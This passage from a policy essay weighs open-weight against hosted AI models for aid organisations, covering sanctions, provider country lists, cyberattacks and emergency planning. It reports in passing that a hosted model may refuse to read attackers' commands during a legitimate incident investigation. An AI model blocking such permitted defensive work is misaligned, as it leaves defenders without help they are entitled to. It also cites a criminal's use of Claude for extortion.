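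Funding is often the weakest point of humanitarian AI projects. DEEP, a platform for analysing humanitarian documents, closed in 2024 when its money ran out, even though many organisations used and valued it. Donors often pay for a pilot and then expect the charity to find the money to keep it running. One advantage of an open-weight model is that if a project loses its funding, another organisation can take the files and continue the work, provided it has the money and staff.

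Staff need training even when the model is hosted. In the first month at Penda, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Managers had to coach them, recruit enthusiastic colleagues as examples and show clinicians how they compared with their peers. A charity that runs an open-weight model would have to do all this and also maintain the server.

### Whose knowledge the models cite

Local control of a model doesn't guarantee that it will draw on local knowledge. In allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations in answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to questions about crises in ten African countries. Only 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% came from UN agencies and other multilateral bodies. The five most-cited organisations accounted for 40.3%.

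Kenyan organisations provided 31 of the 60 local citations, while none of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo came from an organisation based there. Ochiel asked all his questions in English, which put Congolese organisations that publish in French at a disadvantage. Some of the chatbots didn't reveal all their sources, and he couldn't tell how many suitable local sources existed for each question. A UN report may rely on local staff and charities, so the figures measure who gets credit better than they measure whose knowledge the answers contain.

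Open weights alone wouldn't do much to change this. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but like the other chatbots it can cite only what its search finds. Large agencies publish a great deal, in English, on well-known websites, so a search finds their material first. A model answering from memory has similar gaps, whether or not its weights are open, because its training text came largely from the same internet.

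Fine-tuning can help a model speak a local language, as it did with UlizaLlama, but doesn't reliably teach it new facts or where they came from. A retrieval system like the one proposed for ACCORD would be better for this, because its owner chooses the documents it uses. A Congolese health network could fill such a system with its own surveys and have every answer cite them, with either an open-weight or a hosted model. Somebody would first have to collect the surveys, get permission to use them and keep them up to date. Outsiders who ask ChatGPT about an outbreak covered by the surveys still wouldn't see them unless the network also published them where search engines could find them.

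## Humanitarian access under restriction and protection from misuse

A health network can build a service on OpenAI's models in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but not in Syria, because OpenAI doesn't support Syria. Aid organisations often work in places that technology companies avoid, and the people they help there are attractive targets for criminals and armed groups. Strict rules on AI can cut off a service these people rely on, but loose rules can help people who want to attack it.

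### What the humanitarian principles require

Most aid organisations follow four principles. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, whatever their nationality, religion or politics. Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict. Independence means keeping decisions about aid separate from anyone else's political, economic or military aims. The UN General Assembly endorsed the first three in 1991 and independence in 2004.

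These principles help humanitarian organisations gain access, because fighters are more likely to let a convoy through a checkpoint if they believe it isn't helping their enemy. The ICRC has offices in over 90 countries, including Somalia, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen, and its staff can work there only if all sides tolerate them.

The ICRC briefing paper *Humanitarian Principles and Ethical Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how AI could undermine neutrality and independence. A model with a hidden bias might favour one group or region. A humanitarian organisation might use military technology without realising it. If the organisation relies on a private company's opaque tools, the company may influence its decisions or become impossible to replace.

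### Where providers allow their models

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where organisations may use its API. Afghanistan, Myanmar, Palestine, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen are on the list, so war or famine doesn't automatically exclude a country. The list omits Syria, Venezuela, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, China and Russia. Ukraine is included "with certain exceptions", which probably refers to areas under Russian occupation.

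OpenAI may block an account for "accessing or offering access" to its services outside the countries and territories it supports. An organisation in Jordan that ran a chatbot for people in Syria could therefore lose the account it also uses for Yemen and Sudan. Staff may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported country, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, and the company blocks customers who pay with a card or account from one.

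Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns a customer. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already couldn't use Anthropic's commercial services when it tightened its rules in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also excludes organisations more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic wants to stop hostile governments from obtaining data through subsidiaries or distilling its models. Few charities have owners, so the rule is more likely to affect a charity's local contractor or telephone company than the charity itself.

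Companies can continue to exclude a country after the main sanctions on it end. The United States ended its Syria sanctions programme in June 2025 and repealed a major sanctions law that December, but OpenAI's list of supported countries still omits Syria. A user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to reconsider in *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*. In another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, someone replied that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements. That may be right, since some export rules can outlast sanctions, but OpenAI hasn't explained its decision in that thread.

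An organisation can avoid these lists by downloading an open-weight model in Geneva and taking it to Damascus on a laptop. It still has to obey sanctions and export rules on equipment. A small model on an ordinary laptop is unlikely to cause much difficulty, but a server with advanced American chips may need a licence.

### What a sudden cut-off would do

Because the American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A bank could probably manage this, but it would be harder for an aid organisation, which may have staff from dozens of countries. A refugee who contacts a hotline may also have good reason not to say where she comes from. Checking her nationality would create a dangerous record, and refusing to answer her because of it would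 violate impartiality.

Suppose an information service answers 1,000 questions a day using a hosted model that lets its staff work 70% faster, as staff reported in the International Rescue Committee's test. Without the model, the same staff could answer about 590 (1,000 ÷ 1.7). An 18-day suspension would leave more than 7,000 questions unanswered, some of them about where to find a clinic that night. The service could reduce the backlog by switching to another model, but it would first have to check that the replacement gave safe answers in every language it uses.

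A hosted model can also change while the service stays online. Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, argues that aid organisations buy AI as if it were a water tank, which stays the same after delivery. He cites researchers at Stanford and Berkeley who gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks and found that accuracy on one mathematics task fell from 84% to 51%. Those models are old, and one task is a poor measure of a model's overall ability, but an organisation that tests a chatbot only before buying it wouldn't notice such a change.

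Vota also describes a 2025 Humanitarian Leadership Academy survey in which 69% of aid workers used commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many opened free personal accounts, which usually have weaker privacy terms than paid ones. A formal contract for continuous service would not help these workers, because their employers never bought the tools.

### Attacks on aid organisations and hospitals

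Attackers were targeting aid organisations before they had capable AI models. The 2022 Red Cross breach is the best-known case, but there have been others:

| Attack | What happened | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing through USAID, 2021 | Hackers linked to Russian intelligence took over a mailing account of the US aid agency. They wrote to about 3,000 people at more than 150 organisations, at least a quarter of them in development, humanitarian or human rights work. | No sign of it |
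| Save the Children, 2023 | A criminal group called BianLian claimed to have stolen 6.8 terabytes of data. | Not reported |
| UN Development Programme, 2024 | Intruders stole staff and purchasing records from systems in Copenhagen. | Not reported |
| Ukraine relief, October 2025 | Attackers sent staff of the Red Cross, UNICEF and the Norwegian Refugee Council a malicious document that appeared to come from the Ukrainian president's office. | Not reported |
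| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | A criminal used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write ransom demands. Victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. | Yes, a hosted model |

Anthropic disclosed the last case itself. The table probably understates the use of AI, and of open-weight models in particular, because a model run on a criminal's own server leaves no records with a provider. No attack using an open-weight model against an aid organisation is well documented, but this is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

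Even an ordinary cyberattack can seriously harm hospital patients. In June 2024 a ransomware group attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one of them later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI, but if AI made such attacks cheaper, smaller hospitals would be at risk too.

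Criminals also deceive donors and people who need help. After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, the BBC found scammers collecting cryptocurrency with a picture of a firefighter holding a child. Someone had made the picture with Midjourney, a hosted image generator, which gave the firefighter six fingers on one hand. Language models could make it easier to defraud people who need help, for example with a text message in fluent Somali that offers cash aid and asks for an identity number. Writing such a message takes no hacking skill, so either an open or a hosted model could do it. The main advantage of hosting here is that the provider might notice someone producing thousands of these messages.

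### Both kinds of model go to war

Some aid organisations might hope to stay neutral by choosing the right supplier. But armed forces use both open-weight and hosted models.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama on military dialogue. The result, ChatBIT, was a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it couldn't take the weights back. The training set had only about 100,000 dialogues, and Reuters didn't establish that the army had put the tool into service. A few days later Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

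Developers of hosted models have sold them directly to the US military. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the department announced similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI the following month. The developer of a hosted model can limit what a military customer does with it and check whether the customer complies, which Meta couldn't do with ChatBIT. These controls may greatly affect how an army uses AI, but they won't make the supplier look neutral to the army's enemies.

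An aid organisation can still choose how closely to tie itself to a supplier. If it downloads a model, it needn't pay or share data with the developer. A public partnership with a company that also works for one side in a war is harder to explain to the other side. Much depends on local opinion, so an organisation might reasonably use a tool in El Salvador that it would avoid in Yemen.

### How banks treated the UN exemption

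Aid organisations have already negotiated one large exemption from security rules. An asset freeze forbids people to give money or other resources to a listed person or group. In parts of Yemen and north-west Syria, aid organisations had to pay taxes to listed authorities, and banks worried that handling the payments would break the law. Many banks responded by "de-risking", or delaying and refusing business that seemed risky, even if it was legal.

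On 9 December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, introduced by Ireland and the United States. Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) explains that the resolution exempted aid and basic human needs from existing and future UN financial sanctions. Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh (2024), in *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, call this exemption a binding "carve-out". It covers funds, goods and services from UN bodies, the Red Cross movement, charities that take part in UN response plans, and their partners. *HLS PILAC Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) points out that the Council can still decide not to apply the carve-out to a new set of sanctions. The Council at first applied it to the sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida for only two years, but removed the time limit in December 2024.

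Banks' behaviour improved, though not steadily. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* reports that the Norwegian Refugee Council recorded a 40% fall in de-risking in the first nine months, then a 300% increase as of November 2023, after new conflicts broke out. CSIS doesn't give the baseline for the increase, but if it was the lower level, 100 problems would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. Banks that had trusted the exemption could clearly become more cautious when a war started.

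There were smaller successes too. Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) reports that one organisation told researchers banks were investigating fewer of its payments. CSIS describes a charity whose bank had held back money for Yemen. The charity's staff showed the bank's head of compliance the resolution and the matching American licences, and the bank released the payment. This worked because the charity had someone who knew the rules and could get a meeting.

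Suppliers were cautious as well. Stimson Center's *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664* describes businesses that left sanctioned countries altogether, and aid organisations that did the same because they couldn't work out what was legal. In Syria, according to testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), overlapping sanctions from many countries confused banks, suppliers and transport companies, which delayed the ICRC's urgent purchases. Charity & Security Network's *C&SN Bi-weekly Newsletter* (2026) was still advertising a discussion of this overcaution in December 2026.

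Some governments feared that armed groups would exploit the carve-out. Two years later, the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) found no reported evidence that armed groups had diverted aid because of it. Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) reports the same from aid organisations, governments and sanctions experts. Diversion is hard to detect. Aid organisations also have an interest in not finding any, but the sanctions experts don't.

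Hosted AI could count as one of the services that the resolution permits. That wouldn't give a charity in Syria access to ChatGPT, because the resolution allows companies to help but doesn't require them to. It also covers only UN asset freezes, so it doesn't override OpenAI's country list or an American export order like the one in June.

### Designing an exemption for AI

No major AI provider appears to exempt aid organisations from its country restrictions or promise to keep serving them if an export order restricts access. OpenAI and Anthropic offer discounts to non-profits, but these help only with cost. The EU's AI Act exempts military use and scientific research, but not humanitarian work. The closest thing to a humanitarian exemption may be a 2022 US sanctions licence that lets companies offer people in Iran various internet services, including automated translation. It is unclear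 whether the licence covers general chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude Iran anyway.

One option is a vetted access tier for humanitarian organisations. Providers could start with the bodies that Resolution 2664 covers, but they would also need to include small local groups, many of which have no part in UN plans. Recognised organisations would get access in every country where the law allows it in return for accepting checks on their use, much as countries accept inspections in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

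The tier would also attract impostors. In 2021, hackers took over USAID's mailing account and wrote to their victims from the agency's real address, so a familiar name is poor proof of identity. Providers could require security keys, limit most accounts to low-risk work such as translation, and reserve hacking functions for named security staff. They should check organisations and their staff, but not the people who call a hotline. A list of staff could endanger someone working secretly in Myanmar, so it might be safer for a trusted humanitarian body to hold the names and tell the provider only that each person is approved.

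Organisations that already have access would benefit from a guarantee of continuous service. A provider could promise several months' notice before it retires a model, and keep one version unchanged during that time. But it can't promise to keep the service running if its government orders it to stop, so the government would have to issue a standing licence in advance. The licence would cover services such as maternity helplines even if officials writing an urgent order overlooked them. The order might still be a response to a real danger. If someone had found a way to make a model attack hospitals, leaving thousands of humanitarian accounts open would be reckless. The licence could therefore keep only a few functions running, such as translation through an interface that blocks everything else.

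The UN carve-out offers two lessons for writing such a licence. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *NRC recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers* reports that financial firms asked for broad, simply worded exemptions that are the same in every set of sanctions. An exemption that only a specialist lawyer understands will do little to reassure a nervous supplier. The exemption also has to cover everyone the service depends on. CSIS notes that the US Treasury gave separate permission to private shippers using a port in Yemen, because a licence for food is no use if no ship can deliver the food. An AI service similarly depends on a cloud company, a messaging app and a payment processor.

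The third option needs no permission from a provider. An organisation can keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies:

1. Staff choose a model small enough for machines they already have, and check its licence.
2. They test it with real questions in each language they use, after removing personal details, and write down which tasks it does too badly to be trusted with.
3. They store the weights, the tokenizer and the inference code in at least two places.
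4. Every few months they switch off the hosted model for an hour and work with the copy.
5. They repeat the tests whenever they replace the model or change the service.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but a drill may be the only way to discover that nobody still at the organisation knows the password. An offline copy will usually be weaker than the hosted model, and it will lack information about a clinic that opened last week unless someone updates its documents. But an offline copy is the only one of these options that an organisation can adopt without waiting for a company or government to agree.

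### One agency and three tasks

Suppose an aid agency in Sudan wants to use AI to translate hotline messages that contain names, answer the public's questions about aid, and investigate an attack on its own network.

| Task | Open weights on the agency's machines | Ordinary hosted access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate hotline messages | Names stay with the agency, but translation may be worse and the agency has to secure the machine | Often translates better, but the provider receives the names and may store them | The provider still receives the names unless the contract limits what it keeps |
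| Answer public questions | Survives a cut-off, but needs equipment and upkeep | Cheap and easy to start, but the provider can withdraw it | Little extra benefit unless it includes guaranteed service |
| Investigate an attack | No wait for approval and the logs stay private, but needs a powerful machine and skilled staff | May refuse to read attack commands, and the logs leave the agency | Fewer refusals if the agency has approval beforehand, but the provider receives the logs |

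For the hotline, the agency should normally use open weights. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) argue that commercial AI shouldn't process sensitive humanitarian data unless its security, oversight and remedies meet humanitarian standards. They point out that encryption protects messages on the way to a provider, but the model needs readable text. Replacing names with codes helps only a little, because callers give other identifying details.

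A private translation can still be inaccurate. Vinck and Pham's tests found that language models handled plain requests for food or shelter reasonably well, but did worse when fear, stigma or culture shaped what people said. Suppose the hotline gets 400 messages a day, 40 of which describe a threat to someone's safety, and the translation obscures the threat in six of those. Staff read the 34 that still look urgent and a random tenth of the other 366. Every two days, on average, they would find about one of the obscured threats and miss about eleven. They would notice the problem within a week or so, but too late for most of the people who sent those messages. Someone who speaks the language should therefore read every original message, and the agency should use the model to draft translations for colleagues.

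Ordinary hosted access suits the public questions. Most people will ask where to register or when a distribution starts, and the model can answer from a list that staff keep up to date. Some will include their names and medical problems, so the agency should ask them not to and remove what it can before sending the question to the provider. Sudan is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but to offer the same service in Syria, the agency would need a provider that allows it or its own model. It should also keep an offline model ready, and a plain web page with the most important answers in case both models fail.

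Responding to the attack is the hardest of the three tasks to prepare for. As Hugging Face found, a hosted model may refuse to read the attacker's commands during an investigation. The agency could apply for vetted access now, but it would still have to send its logs to the provider, and the hotline's callers may appear in them. Running GLM-5.2 would avoid both problems. At the price assumed earlier, a rented server large enough for it costs about $500 a day, which many agencies could afford in an emergency. Few have staff who could set it up during an attack, so the agency should arrange this beforehand with a security firm or a larger aid organisation. It should also keep callers' names out of its system logs, so that investigators don't have to decide who may see them.
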